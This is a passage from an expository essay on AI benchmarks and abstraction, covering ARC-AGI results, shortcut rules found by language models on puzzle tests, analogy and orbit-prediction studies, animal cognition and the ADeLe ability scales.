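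Such gains may not carry over to other games. Before launch, the foundation tested a harness that researchers at Duke University had developed using three public games. On a variant of another game, the harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On yet another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

### Fewer actions than people

Before launch, the makers expected that even a machine that solved the games would need many more actions than a person. They now report that they were wrong about the best models. At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

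Their expectation had been reasonable. A small network won an early contest on preview games by learning which actions changed the screen and then trying many of them. It scored 12.58%, and brute-force methods of this kind still use far more actions than people do. The strongest language models, by contrast, usually finish a game about as efficiently as a person would once they understand how it works.

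This is direct evidence against the claim that machines always need more experience than people to learn something new, but it has two limits. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for thousands of words between moves. The count also starts when the game does, so it leaves out everything the model learned in training, just as it leaves out what a person learned in childhood.

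A machine that uses few actions can still cost more than a person. ARC Prize paid people about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Astra's 99.9% run covered 55 games at about $342 each, or about 27 times as much. That ratio could fall quickly as computing gets cheaper, so it is better evidence of when such a machine would be worth using than of how well it abstracts.

### Whether the versions measure one quantity

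If each version tested a higher level of the same ability, a model's score on one would be a good predictor of its score on the next. Nineteen of the models that ARC Prize lists from June to November 2026 have results on both the second and third versions, and their rankings on the two are similar, with a rank correlation of about 0.89. So the versions have something in common, although this may partly reflect the tendency of newer and larger models to do better on most tests.

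The gaps between models' scores, however, vary widely from test to test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, an update that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in October, is 5.8 points behind Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the harder grids but 67 points behind on the games. The difference is even greater for Inkling 2 Small, a Thinking Machines model that ties with Sonnet on the first version.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
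|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |

Some of the difference may come from the harness, because the list combines results from both harnesses. Astra's largest gain from having its reasoning preserved was at low effort, where its score rose from 17.5% to 98.0%, a factor of 5.6. If Sonnet had its reasoning preserved and DeepSeek did not, the same factor would raise DeepSeek's score only to about 33%, less than half of Sonnet's.

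The formula also widens the gap between the two models by squaring the ratio of actions. If both finished every level at a steady pace, a score of 72.44% would mean using about 1.2 times as many actions as people, and 5.81% about 4.1 times as many. The second model would then have used about 3.5 times as many actions as the first, but the first model's score is more than 12 times as high. But a model with 5.81% probably left many levels unfinished, and the score alone isn't enough to tell how many.

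Practice on similar puzzles could explain the rest. The grid format has been public since 2019, and a developer can easily generate and check millions of imitations, so a model may do well on grids without being equally good at unfamiliar problems. Or the models may be about equally good at finding rules but differ in exploring, remembering and choosing goals, which the grids hardly test.

GPT-5.6's scores make a single scale harder to defend. It beats Sonnet by almost nine points on the second version but trails it by 65 points on the third. Better memory tripled its score on the public games, and a similar gain on the private games would bring its score there to about 22%, still far below Sonnet's.

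A fairer comparison would run all four models in the same harness, with the same memory and tools for running code. If DeepSeek then caught up with Sonnet, its low score would reflect poor management of what it had learned. Frieder's contest entry suggests that such help can raise scores a lot. It ran a compressed open-weight model on a single graphics processor, kept confirmed and rejected rules in files, and scored 75.56% on the third version's public leaderboard. But the project also trained some of its weights by reinforcement learning, so the score can't be attributed to the files alone.

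For now, a score of about 80% on the grid puzzles is poor evidence of how well a model will perform when it isn't told what the task is. Forecasters who treated the second version of ARC as a measure of general abstraction would have badly misjudged several of these models.

### Whether the makers keep moving the goalposts

The foundation has released a new test each time machines came close to passing the last one, and it still does not call the best models AGI. Machines have also passed 85% faster on each version, taking about five years on the first, at most 15 months on the second and just over five months on the third. If every success leads to a harder test, critics can fairly ask what result would count as human level. Chen and colleagues make a similar complaint about sceptics in general.

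The makers reply that they have not changed their definition of AGI, which is the ability to learn any skill as efficiently as people do. Each test measures the "residual gap" between that standard and current machines, and the gap is "definitionally a moving target" because machines improve. They also said at launch that a perfect score on the third version would not prove AGI. Its games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of the real world.

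This is a good answer to the charge of changing the definition. If a machine fails a test made of tasks that ordinary people can do, it still falls short of them in some way, but it may also fall short in other ways even if it passes. So nobody should have expected a single set of puzzles to establish that a machine can learn any skill.

The reply is weaker as a defence of the makers' judgement about what machines lack. They chose action efficiency as the measure of intelligence for the third version and predicted that it would keep separating people from machines, but that prediction failed within six months. Their reasons for thinking the next ability is harder now deserve less weight. Companies may also have trained on imitations of the games, as the makers suspect they did with the grids. Although ARC Prize can keep its games secret, it can't inspect the companies' training data to find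 out.

The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. Faisal reports that it will target an "invention gap" with tasks that require new ideas instead of applying known ones. The first three versions had a natural standard because untrained people could solve every puzzle or game. If ordinary people can also solve the new tasks, a machine's failure will again show a gap between it and them. But if the tasks need invention that few people ever manage, the critics will be right that the foundation has raised the standard for human level.

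## Right answers reached by unintended rules

ARC's makers count a puzzle as solved when every cell of the answer grid is right. They take a correct grid as evidence that the solver found the rule they had in mind, but a different rule can sometimes produce the same grid.

Psychologists distinguish performance, a person's score on a test, from competence, the underlying ability the test should measure. The linguist Noam Chomsky made the distinction famous. In an extreme example from *Second-Order Systematicity of Associative Learning*, a person whose view of a page is blocked can't read it but still knows how to read. In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to comparisons between people and machines. According to *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, he argued that when researchers test the two groups differently, the scores can be a poor guide to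 ability.

A test score can overstate or understate what someone understands. Suppose that in a true-or-false quiz, every long statement is true and every short one is false. A pupil who notices this can get full marks without knowing the subject. The pupil has used a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on the test cases but relies on features irrelevant to the intended concept. Another pupil may know every answer but skip a line on the answer sheet and get most of them wrong.

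### Removing the top and bottom objects

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) looks for shortcuts in the answers of three leading models of that year: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The test was ConceptARC, which has 160 simple puzzles with three test grids each, for a total of 480 tasks. For every task, a model had to produce the grid and state its rule in words.

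In one puzzle, each grid contains several coloured shapes, and the intended rule is to remove the top one and the bottom one. A person who took the test wrote this rule, and Claude wrote it in slightly different words. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that stands for each colour, and remove the first two. This rule fits all the examples but gave the wrong answer for the test grid. The rule from o3, to remove every shape tied for smallest, doesn't fit even the examples.

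Two invented grids show how these rules can agree or come apart:

| Shapes from top to bottom | Intended rule removes | Gemini's rule removes | o3's rule removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue (2 cells), green (4), red (5), yellow (2) | Blue and yellow | Blue and yellow | Blue and yellow |
| Yellow (5), blue (2), red (3), green (4) | Yellow and green | Blue and red | Blue |

If a test contained only grids like the first, all three rules would score 100%.

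In another puzzle, the solver has to pick the colour in the middle of a row. The colours are numbered, with blue as 1, red as 2 and green as 3. This time o3 stated the intended rule. Claude's rule was to list the colours that appear least often and choose the one with the second-lowest number, which happened to give the right answer. For a row of blue, red and green, both rules give red. If the order is green, blue, red, the intended rule gives blue, but Claude's rule still gives red.

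Some shortcuts come closer to the intended idea. When the task was to find the shape at the bottom of a stack, Claude chose the colour with the lowest density, meaning the number of visible cells divided by the area of the box around them. This worked on the examples because covered shapes often have fewer visible cells, but it would fail if a hollow frame lay on top.

### Too high with text, too low with images

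Beger and colleagues gave the models the test in two versions. The text version showed each grid as a table of digits, with a different digit for each colour, and the other showed it as a picture. The researchers ran both versions with and without Python, a programming language that the models could use to analyse the grids.

| Correct grids | Text | Text with Python | Images | Images with Python |
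|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 75.6% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 60.4% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 55.0% | 5.2% | 6.9% |

People, who saw images, scored 73%. Going by the text scores alone, o3 had slightly overtaken them.

The researchers then classified the rules by hand as intended, unintended but consistent with the examples, or wrong. One person classified each rule and a second reviewed it. Four people separately classified a sample of 192 rules, and any two of them agreed 84.8% of the time on average. The model's grid matched its stated rule in over 90% of the cases the researchers examined. The rules therefore seem a reasonable guide to how the model found its grids, although it could have found a grid some other way and described it with a rule afterwards.

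When given the tasks as text and allowed to use Python, o3 gave an unintended or wrong rule for about 27% of its correct grids. The figure was about the same for Gemini, 19% for Claude and 7% for people. Counting only tasks with both a correct grid and the intended rule lowers o3's score from 75.6% to about 55%.

With images, by contrast, accuracy understated the models' ability to find rules. Using Python, o3 stated the intended rule in 40.0% of tasks but produced the right grid in only 29.2%. For Gemini, the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid or put an object slightly out of place, so poor vision accounted for some of their wrong answers. But o3 also stated the intended rule less often with images than with text, where it did so in about 57% of tasks.

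### Gaps in the human comparison

The 7% figure for people is uncertain because nearly 19% of the rules in the human data were missing or too unclear to classify. The data came from an earlier experiment, which collected rules only for correct answers. Leaving out the unclassified rules raises the share of unintended and wrong rules from 7% to 9%. If all the unclassified rules had been shortcuts, which is very unlikely, the share would be 26%, almost the same as o3's.

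People also had less opportunity to use this kind of shortcut, because they saw pictures, and nobody would sort colours by number when looking at a picture with no digits in it. Researchers have not tested whether people would do so if given tables of digits. Beger and colleagues accept this, but reply that they are disputing others' claim that high scores on digit tables prove humanlike abstraction.

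The models are also old. Mondorf and colleagues report that a newer open model, Qwen3.5-27B, scores 86.67% on the original ConceptARC. The improvement could come from better rules or more effective shortcuts, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

### Five uses of one rule

The nearest thing to a repeat on models of 2026 comes from three members of the same team. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, reasoned that someone who really has a rule can use it in several ways. They took the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and gave five models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, five jobs for each puzzle:

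- write a program that carries out the rule
- judge whether each of five new pairs of grids follows it
- invent a new pair that follows it
- repair a pair that breaks it
- work backwards from an "after" grid to a possible "before" grid

The models produced the right grid for 63% to 89% of the puzzles in the usual test, but did all five jobs correctly for only 21% to 58%. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest score in the usual test, 63.4%, but did all five jobs correctly nearly twice as often as MiniMax M2.5, which had scored 72.9%. On 50 new puzzles that the team made by hand, no model did all five jobs correctly more than 8% of the time.

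Much of this drop would be expected from chance alone. A solver with an independent 85% chance of success at each job would complete all five only 44% of the time. To allow for this, the researchers took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had already passed everything. At least one failure appeared in 25.5% of trials when it did each of the five jobs once more, and in 20.2% when it did a single job five times. So simple repetition would account for most of the failures, and switching between uses of the rule added only a little.

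The researchers also compared each model's answers with its own program. When the program fitted all of a puzzle's examples but the model got another job wrong, the wrong answer agreed with the program only 21% of the time. They take the disagreement in the other 79% of cases as evidence that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. Some of that disagreement is unavoidable, because an answer that breaks the right rule must also disagree with a program that states it. The models also did each job in a fresh session, without seeing the program.

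The 21% is more informative because in those cases the model had apparently found a second rule that the examples allow. Its answer was marked wrong, even though it was consistent with a program that fitted every example.

No group of people has done the five jobs, so nobody knows how far human scores would fall. Most of the model runs also used low reasoning effort to save money. The results are good evidence that these models can use a rule less reliably than a correct grid suggests, but they don't show how the models compare with people.

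### Letters in an unfamiliar order

Hofstadter's letter puzzles led to a similar dispute. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did as well as people or better on several kinds of analogy, including analogies between strings of letters. But the alphabet appears often in a language model's training data, so GPT-3 might have relied on familiar sequences.

Critics therefore changed the alphabet. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, used an invented alphabet and made some sequences skip every other letter. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, shuffled the letters or replaced them with symbols. If the alphabet begins m, q, a, t, z, and the task is to replace the last letter of a string with its successor, the correct answer for mqa is mqt, but a system that falls back on the ordinary alphabet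 will write mqb.

GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did much worse with the altered alphabets, while people did about as well as before. Lewis and Mitchell found that the models could usually name the next letter in an altered alphabet but often failed to use this ability in the analogies.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that language models can solve the altered puzzles too. Their models did better when they could run code for tasks such as counting. On this view, the earlier failures came from weak counting, much as o3's failures with images came partly from weak vision. Whether this answers the critics depends on which ability is being tested. Seeing that two changes are alike doesn't require counting, so letting the model use a tool to count seems fair. But if the claim is that a model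 can solve unfamiliar puzzles unaided, its use of code still has to be explained.

Newer models have changed the picture. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave five of them 1,200 problems each in a scrambled alphabet:

| Model | Neighbouring letters | Every second letter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.17% | 97.33% |
| Kimi K3 | 90.50% | 85.33% |
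| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.67% | 76.00% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.33% | 62.67% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.67% | 29.50% |

People in an earlier study scored 51.5% on the problems with every second letter. GPT-5.4's result makes it hard to argue that language models in general can't carry an analogy over to a new alphabet. The other models' scores varied more between kinds of problem. Qwen3.8-27B scored 62.67% overall on the harder problems but only 3% on those that required finding and correcting a letter that broke the sequence. Long and colleagues used only one scrambled alphabet and six kinds of change, so even a nearly perfect score shows ability on a small range of analogies.

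Familiar material can also mislead a model when the prompt explains exactly what to do. *Semantic Deception* (De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) replaced digits and signs with words, so that 34,825 + 6,071 became "what is the capital of France, answer in one word". The prompt explained the code and asked for the sum. GPT-4o always treated the prompt as an addition problem, but the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek R1 sometimes answered the question about France instead. The study used only five sums, and the models are now old, but extra reasoning evidently didn't prevent a strongly learned response.

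### Predicting planets without Newton's law

In astronomy, accurate prediction came before the explanation. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained why. In Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the distance doubles, the force falls to a quarter.

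Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law of gravitation. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is an exact match. They then trained it further on examples of gravitational force and had it predict the force in other cases. Finally, they used a program to search for the formula that best summarised its predictions.

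The search gave a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)). Three of the five didn't include the distance. When Vafa and colleagues repeated the search with a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law every time, so the method can recover the law when a model's predictions follow it.

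Networks trained on the board game Othello nearly always chose legal moves. But when researchers trained one to reconstruct the board, the board it produced often had pieces wrong while still allowing the same legal next moves as the real one. This suggests that the network had kept the information it needed to choose legal moves and lost some of the rest.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the orbit result to the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own symbol. Before training, the network represented neighbouring intervals as no more alike than distant ones, and it never learned an accurate map of space. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues instead entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added small random errors to the training data so that the network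 would learn to recover from its own mistakes.

What the network then learned depended on how many past positions it could use. With the last 100, its internal activity recorded the shape of the ellipse almost exactly (an R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only the last two, it recorded the force almost exactly (0.999) and the ellipse less well. Two positions are enough for Newton's method because together they give the planet's location and velocity.

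The network that used ellipses made better predictions, because fitting a curve through many points reduces the effect of small errors. So training for accuracy alone would favour Kepler's concept over Newton's, which counts against the argument that predicting well enough forces a model to find the deepest explanation. An ellipse is a real abstraction, but it describes only one kind of path. If another massive body passed close by, the planet would leave its ellipse, while Newton's law would still apply. Liu and colleagues suspect that only a network with the force law would predict well in situations very unlike its training, though they did not test this. Both studies also used small networks trained only on orbits.

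### Replacing numbers with variables

*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) tested abstraction more directly by having models turn word problems into formulas. In one problem, Janet gets 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. If a, b, c and d stand for these four numbers, she earns (a − b − c) × d, or $18 a day. In a matching problem, a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks, sets aside 89 and 53, and sells the rest for $17 each. The same formula gives $3,485.

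For 214 such pairs, each model had to solve the second problem directly, write a formula for the first, and apply its own formula to the numbers in the second. Two models with nearly equal scores on the direct problems turned out to be quite different:

| Model | Direct solution | Own formula, ordinary numbers | Own formula, largest numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 91.6% | 86.9% | 43.5% |
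| Qwen3-8B | 90.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |

The last column measures arithmetic more than abstraction. Qwen3-32B wrote the right formula for 191 of the problems. When it applied those formulas, it got 181 answers right with ordinary numbers but only 90 with the largest. The formulas had not changed, so the additional errors must have come from the calculation. Barman and colleagues count this as a failure to follow a rule, since a rule should hold for new values. But a calculator would prevent most of these errors, so for a forecaster they are an easy problem to solve.

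In another test, they found the opposite error. They gave the models a rule for adding numbers one column at a time and asked for every step. With five-digit numbers, Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 sums right, but every step was correct in only 24 of them. In the other 66, it must have reached the sum some other way or made mistakes in the written steps that didn't affect the answer.

All ten models in the study have public weights, and none is among the strongest of 2026. The researchers also told the models which numbers to replace with variables, and choosing those numbers is often the hardest part of forming an abstraction. The AI systems that produced the year's mathematical proofs can handle variables well enough that Lean accepts every step.

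### Whether the rule matters if the answer is right

People use shortcuts too, so a machine could use some and still be at human level. In the ConceptARC study, though, people seem to have used fewer. People's unintended rules usually still described objects and shapes, while the models' rules more often described cells, rows and numbers. A rule about objects is more likely to be useful outside a grid.

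It is harder to say why the designers' rule should be the right one. A different rule can fit every example seen so far, as the false rule for binary addition did. Barman and colleagues borrow a similar case from the philosopher Saul Kripke, an operation called "quus" that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise.

The ARC puzzles include less artificial cases. In one, each row of a 3 by 3 grid has a single grey cell, and its position determines the row's new colour. Two published programs generate more examples of this puzzle, and both fit the originals. One keeps the grids at 3 by 3, while the other uses wider grids and divides each row into three regions. When Beger, Yi and Mitchell tested the models' programs on the broader kind of examples across all the puzzles, only about 3% passed. They blame the broader examples, because nobody could have inferred those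 rules from the original puzzles.

In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) warn that a human point of view can distort such comparisons, and point out that a mechanism can be sufficient for a task without being necessary. Calling a rule "unintended" therefore isn't enough to show that a machine lacks abstraction. For a system that receives only digits, the order of the digits is as much a part of the puzzle as the position of the shapes.

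A forecaster might say that none of this matters as long as the answers are right. The ConceptARC results suggest otherwise, because the unintended rules often gave wrong answers. Combining the published percentages for text with Python shows how often each kind of rule led to a correct grid:

| Model | Intended rule | Unintended rule that fits the examples |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 96% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 54% |
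| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77% | 36% |

Some of the difference may arise because models use unintended rules more often on harder puzzles. But both kinds of rule fitted every example the model was given, and the intended rules were far more reliable on the next grid.

If a machine follows an unintended rule perfectly, its score is the share of cases in which that rule and the intended one agree. Suppose an insurer should pay a claim if the policy was active on the day the damage happened, but its software checks whether the customer has paid this month's premium. Most people claim soon after the damage, so the two rules might agree on 98 claims in 100. Then a storm damages roofs across a region, and many owners discover the leaks only months later, after changing insurers. If the rules now agree on 80 claims in 100, the software's accuracy falls to 80%, a drop that testing it on the earlier claims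 would not have predicted.

Beger and colleagues tested for such rules by replacing the digits in ARC puzzles with symbols such as ! and ?, which have no numerical order. This breaks a rule that sorts colours by number but not one about shapes. Averaged over two runs, GPT-5.2's score fell from about 79% to 65% on the first version of ARC and from 23% to 15% on the second. Some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar format rather than from shortcuts. Even without the digits, the model kept more than four fifths of its score on the first version.

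How well a test score forecasts performance at work depends on how often the intended and unintended rules would give different answers there. If next year's tasks resemble the test, a high score is good evidence that the machine will do them well, whichever rule it used. The score is much weaker evidence for jobs in which conditions change.

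## From the evidence to an estimate

If a machine has for years translated contracts as well as professional translators do, we can tell without looking inside it that it has enough abstraction for that job, given its memory, tools and training.

A failure is harder to interpret. If the machine mistranslates a clause on page 90 that depends on a definition on page 2, it may lack the legal concept, or its software may have cut off the early pages. A failure is evidence of too little abstraction only if the machine's memory, perception, tools and training were good enough for the task.

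### Upper and lower bounds

Let A be a system's level of abstraction and R its other resources. Let T(R) be the least abstraction needed for a given job with those resources. This simplifies abstraction to a single quantity. If the system does the job, T(R) is at most A, which is an upper bound. If it fails, T(R) is greater than A, which is a lower bound.

Better memory or tools can reduce the abstraction a job requires, but they shouldn't increase it, because a system can ignore what it doesn't need. An upper bound based on a past success therefore still holds after memory or tools improve, but a lower bound based on a past failure may not. GPT-5.6's low score on the ARC-AGI-3 games gave a lower bound that didn't last, because better memory nearly tripled the score with the same weights.

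Human-level intelligence covers many tasks, and this partly reverses the advantage. If three jobs require abstraction of 40, 70 and 95 on some scale, a machine needs 95 to do all three. Success at the first two puts no upper bound on what the third requires, but a well-controlled failure at any one of them puts a lower bound on what the whole set requires. The mathematical proofs of 2026 therefore limit how much abstraction research mathematics can require, with the computing power the companies used, but not how much running a school can require.

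To get a good lower bound, researchers have to rule out other explanations for a failure. They can give the machine more memory, replace pictures with text, or add tools, and see whether it still fails. Willkomm and colleagues' experiment with reversing and keeping came close to this standard. Their network could nearly always solve the two parts of a problem separately, so trouble with the parts didn't explain its failures, though more varied training might have helped.

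### People and other animals

A person's level of abstraction is enough for human-level intelligence when combined with a person's memory, senses and education. It may be more than a machine needs. People can keep only a few new items in mind at once, so they may need good concepts where a machine could store the details.

Other animals could supply a lower bound if they resembled people in everything except abstraction. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin’s mistake*, argue that abstraction is indeed the main difference between human and animal minds. They hold that animals learn about relations they can perceive, but only people reason systematically about relations between relations. Even preschool children understand that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, though a nest looks nothing like a doghouse.

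Some experiments seem to contradict them. In one kind of test, an animal sees a pair such as AA and has to choose BB over CD, because BB, like AA, is a pair of identical items. Chimpanzees, orangutans and a gorilla have passed such tests, and baboons and pigeons have passed versions with larger groups of pictures. Penn and colleagues reply that an animal can pass by judging how varied each group looks, without any concept of sameness.

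Researchers measure variety by entropy, the average number of bits needed to identify an item picked at random from the group. Sixteen identical icons have an entropy of 0 bits and sixteen different ones have 4. Two different icons have only 1 bit, which is harder to tell from 0. In an experiment by Joël Fagot and colleagues, two baboons and two people learned the task with groups of 16 icons, then were tested with the sample reduced to two. This made little difference to the people. The baboons did as well as before when the two icons were the same, but fell to chance when they were different, as we would expect if they had been judging variety. With only two baboons, though, the experiment can't show what the species is capable of.

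Bownds (2008), in *Discontinuity between human and nonhuman minds?*, reports that the paper met with mainly vigorous opposition and some support. One critic was Edward Wasserman, whose experiments had suggested the entropy explanation. In *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds* (2008), he warns that Penn and colleagues may dismiss animals' abilities too quickly, and adds that nobody yet knows how relational thought develops in children.

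Other critics accept that there is a large gap but explain it differently. Gentner and Christie (2008) agree that people's ability with relations is central, but think language and other symbol systems are central too. They argue that a child uses analogy to learn language, and that words for relations then make further analogies easier. Lupyan (2008), in *Taking symbols for granted?*, finds the evidence of a gap convincing and asks whether external symbols produced it. Michael Tomasello and Hannes Rakoczy had gone further, suggesting that a child who survived alone on a desert island would grow up with cognitive skills not very different from those of other great apes. Penn and colleagues reject this because they think language and culture can't fully explain the gap.

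This dispute matters for the threshold because language models train on human words and notations from the beginning. If Gentner, Christie and Lupyan are right, much of people's abstraction comes from these symbols, which earlier generations invented. If Penn and colleagues are right, human ancestors also needed a new way of representing relations, and a machine may need an equivalent. Either way, comparing people with chimpanzees doesn't give a clear lower bound. Chimpanzees also lack schooling and have brains about a third the size of a person's, so we can't tell how much of their failure to do human jobs comes from weaker abstraction.

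### What genes can tell us

Another argument starts from the genetic similarity between people and chimpanzees, whose genomes differ in about 35 million single letters, or roughly 1.2% of the DNA that lines up in both species. A list of those differences would take about 40 megabytes. About half of the changes happened in the chimpanzee lineage, and most of the rest probably have no effect on the brain. If so little new information separates human ancestors from other apes, human-level abstraction may need only a few new mechanisms, or perhaps just more of what apes already have.

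But 20 megabytes could hold more than 100,000 copies of the 150-character sorting program discussed earlier. The count also leaves out longer insertions and deletions, and a change to one letter can disable a whole gene. So the genetic difference could reflect either a new mechanism or a larger version of an old one. It also measures how far humans are from apes, and nobody knows how a language model's abilities compare with an ape's.

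In 2015 the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach used the complexity of the genome and known gaps to estimate what was missing from AI. Grace (2016), in *Joscha Bach on remaining steps to human-level AI*, a post for the research group AI Impacts, reports his estimate as about 12 to 200 regularities still to be understood. Bach's example of a regularity is backpropagation, the method that calculates how much each weight in a network contributed to an error.

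At one discovery a year, this estimate would put human-level AI between 12 and 200 years away. At ten a year, it would be between 14 months and 20 years. The published summary doesn't list the regularities, so nobody can check how many of them researchers have found since. Transformers or the training of reasoning models might count. Bach also thought that most of the interesting features of human minds and motivation come from our primate heritage. A machine might not need those features to do human jobs, in which case it could require fewer discoveries.

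### Why evolution's success may mislead us

We can't straightforwardly infer how hard it was for intelligence to evolve from the fact that it evolved on Earth. Whether intelligent life appears on one suitable planet in ten or one in a trillion, everyone able to ask the question lives on a planet where it appeared. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2012 as a flaw in the argument that engineers, who can plan, should be able to produce human-level intelligence because evolution did so without foresight.

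Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this. On some views, our existence does favour the first possibility, because the universe would then contain more observers. Shulman and Bostrom also looked for evidence in the timing of evolution and in abilities that evolved more than once. Crows and octopuses, for example, evolved their problem-solving ability separately from apes. They are not our ancestors, so we would still be here if they had stayed simple. Their abilities are therefore better evidence that evolution can reach that level without extraordinary luck.

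The final step, from something like an ape to a person, seems to have happened only once. The more Penn and colleagues are right about a break between animal and human minds, the less crows' intelligence counts as evidence that this step is easy.

Even if evolution's success is a fair guide, copying its method could take an extremely large amount of computing. *Evolutionary argument for human-level AI*, an article on the Alignment Forum, reports Shulman and Bostrom's argument that matching the computing involved in the evolution of intelligence would take more than a century of Moore's Law. If computing power doubles every two years, it grows about 10^15-fold in a century. The amount evolution used is an upper bound in the same sense as before, because blind search on that scale was enough and engineers can start from working networks and a written record of human thought.

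### Rating tasks and models on the same scales

A forecaster would ideally measure how much abstraction a job demands and how much a machine has, then compare the two. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, developed a method called ADeLe that does something like this for test questions. It has 18 scales, of which 11 cover mental abilities, five cover knowledge, and the last two record how unusual a question is and how long it takes. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or more. One of the 11 covers conceptualisation, learning and abstraction, with examples like these:

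| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| 0 | Recalling the name of Abraham Lincoln's father |
| 1 | Continuing the sequence a, c, e, g |
| 2 | Guessing what a "brolly" is when someone opens one in the rain |
| 3 | Finding tactics for Chinese chess while playing it for the first time |
| 4 | Judging which patterns of shapes are valid as the rules change step by step |
| 5 or more | Doing the same when the rules refer to themselves and apply at several sizes |

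The researchers had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale. Five people also rated a sample and settled their larger disagreements through discussion. On the abstraction scale, GPT-4o's agreement with them was 0.82 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. As a rule of thumb, about a tenth as many people should be able to answer a question at each level as at the level below.

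To find a model's ability on one scale, the researchers use only questions that make no higher demand on any other scale. They plot the model's success rate at each level, fit a curve, and define the ability as the level at which the model has a 50% chance of success. For example, Llama-3.1-405B scored 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences and answered 62% of the 3,785 relevant questions correctly. Adding 500 copies of each of the 699 hardest questions would lower that percentage to below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3.

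Other researchers have tried to discover models' basic abilities from patterns in test scores across many models. The ADeLe Team point out that one such study found three abilities, another found one, and a third found two. This kind of analysis misses any ability that every model has or that every model lacks, because such an ability can't explain differences between their scores. The results therefore change as new models appear, whereas ADeLe's scales stay the same.

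ADeLe can also predict which questions a model will get right. Suppose a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because its second ability is too low. For their main predictions, the researchers trained a small statistical program on each model's past results. They then measured how often it gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. A coin toss would score 0.5. The table compares ADeLe with a language model trained to make the same predictions and with a simpler method based on the words in each question:

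| What the program had to predict | ADeLe ratings | Trained language model | Words in the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

ADeLe's advantage grew as the questions became less familiar, which suggests that its scales capture something general. Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B, but that figure seems to be GPT-4o's score of 0.88 on the measure in the table, for new questions from familiar tasks. On new tasks, GPT-4o's score was 0.85.

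The predictions were worse for o1, the strongest of the 15 models, scoring 0.71 on new benchmarks compared with 0.83 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues partly attribute this to a shortage of hard questions, since o1 answered 84% of the set correctly. Only 129 of the questions they used to measure abstraction were at the top level. Models have improved a lot since then, and the ADeLe Team have called for new versions of the scales.

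### What ADeLe would need to locate a threshold

Setting a threshold for human-level performance also requires knowing where people fall on the scales. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) used results from school exams and reasoning tests to estimate what share of the world's population could answer each question. With each level, that share fell about 32-fold on the scale for how long a question takes, about fivefold for knowledge, and hardly at all for comprehension, rather than tenfold as the rule of thumb predicts. Two extra levels would therefore divide the number of people who succeed by about 1,000 on the time scale and by 26 on the knowledge scale. A model with an ability of 4 on both could be exceptional compared with people on the time scale and much closer to ordinary on the knowledge scale.

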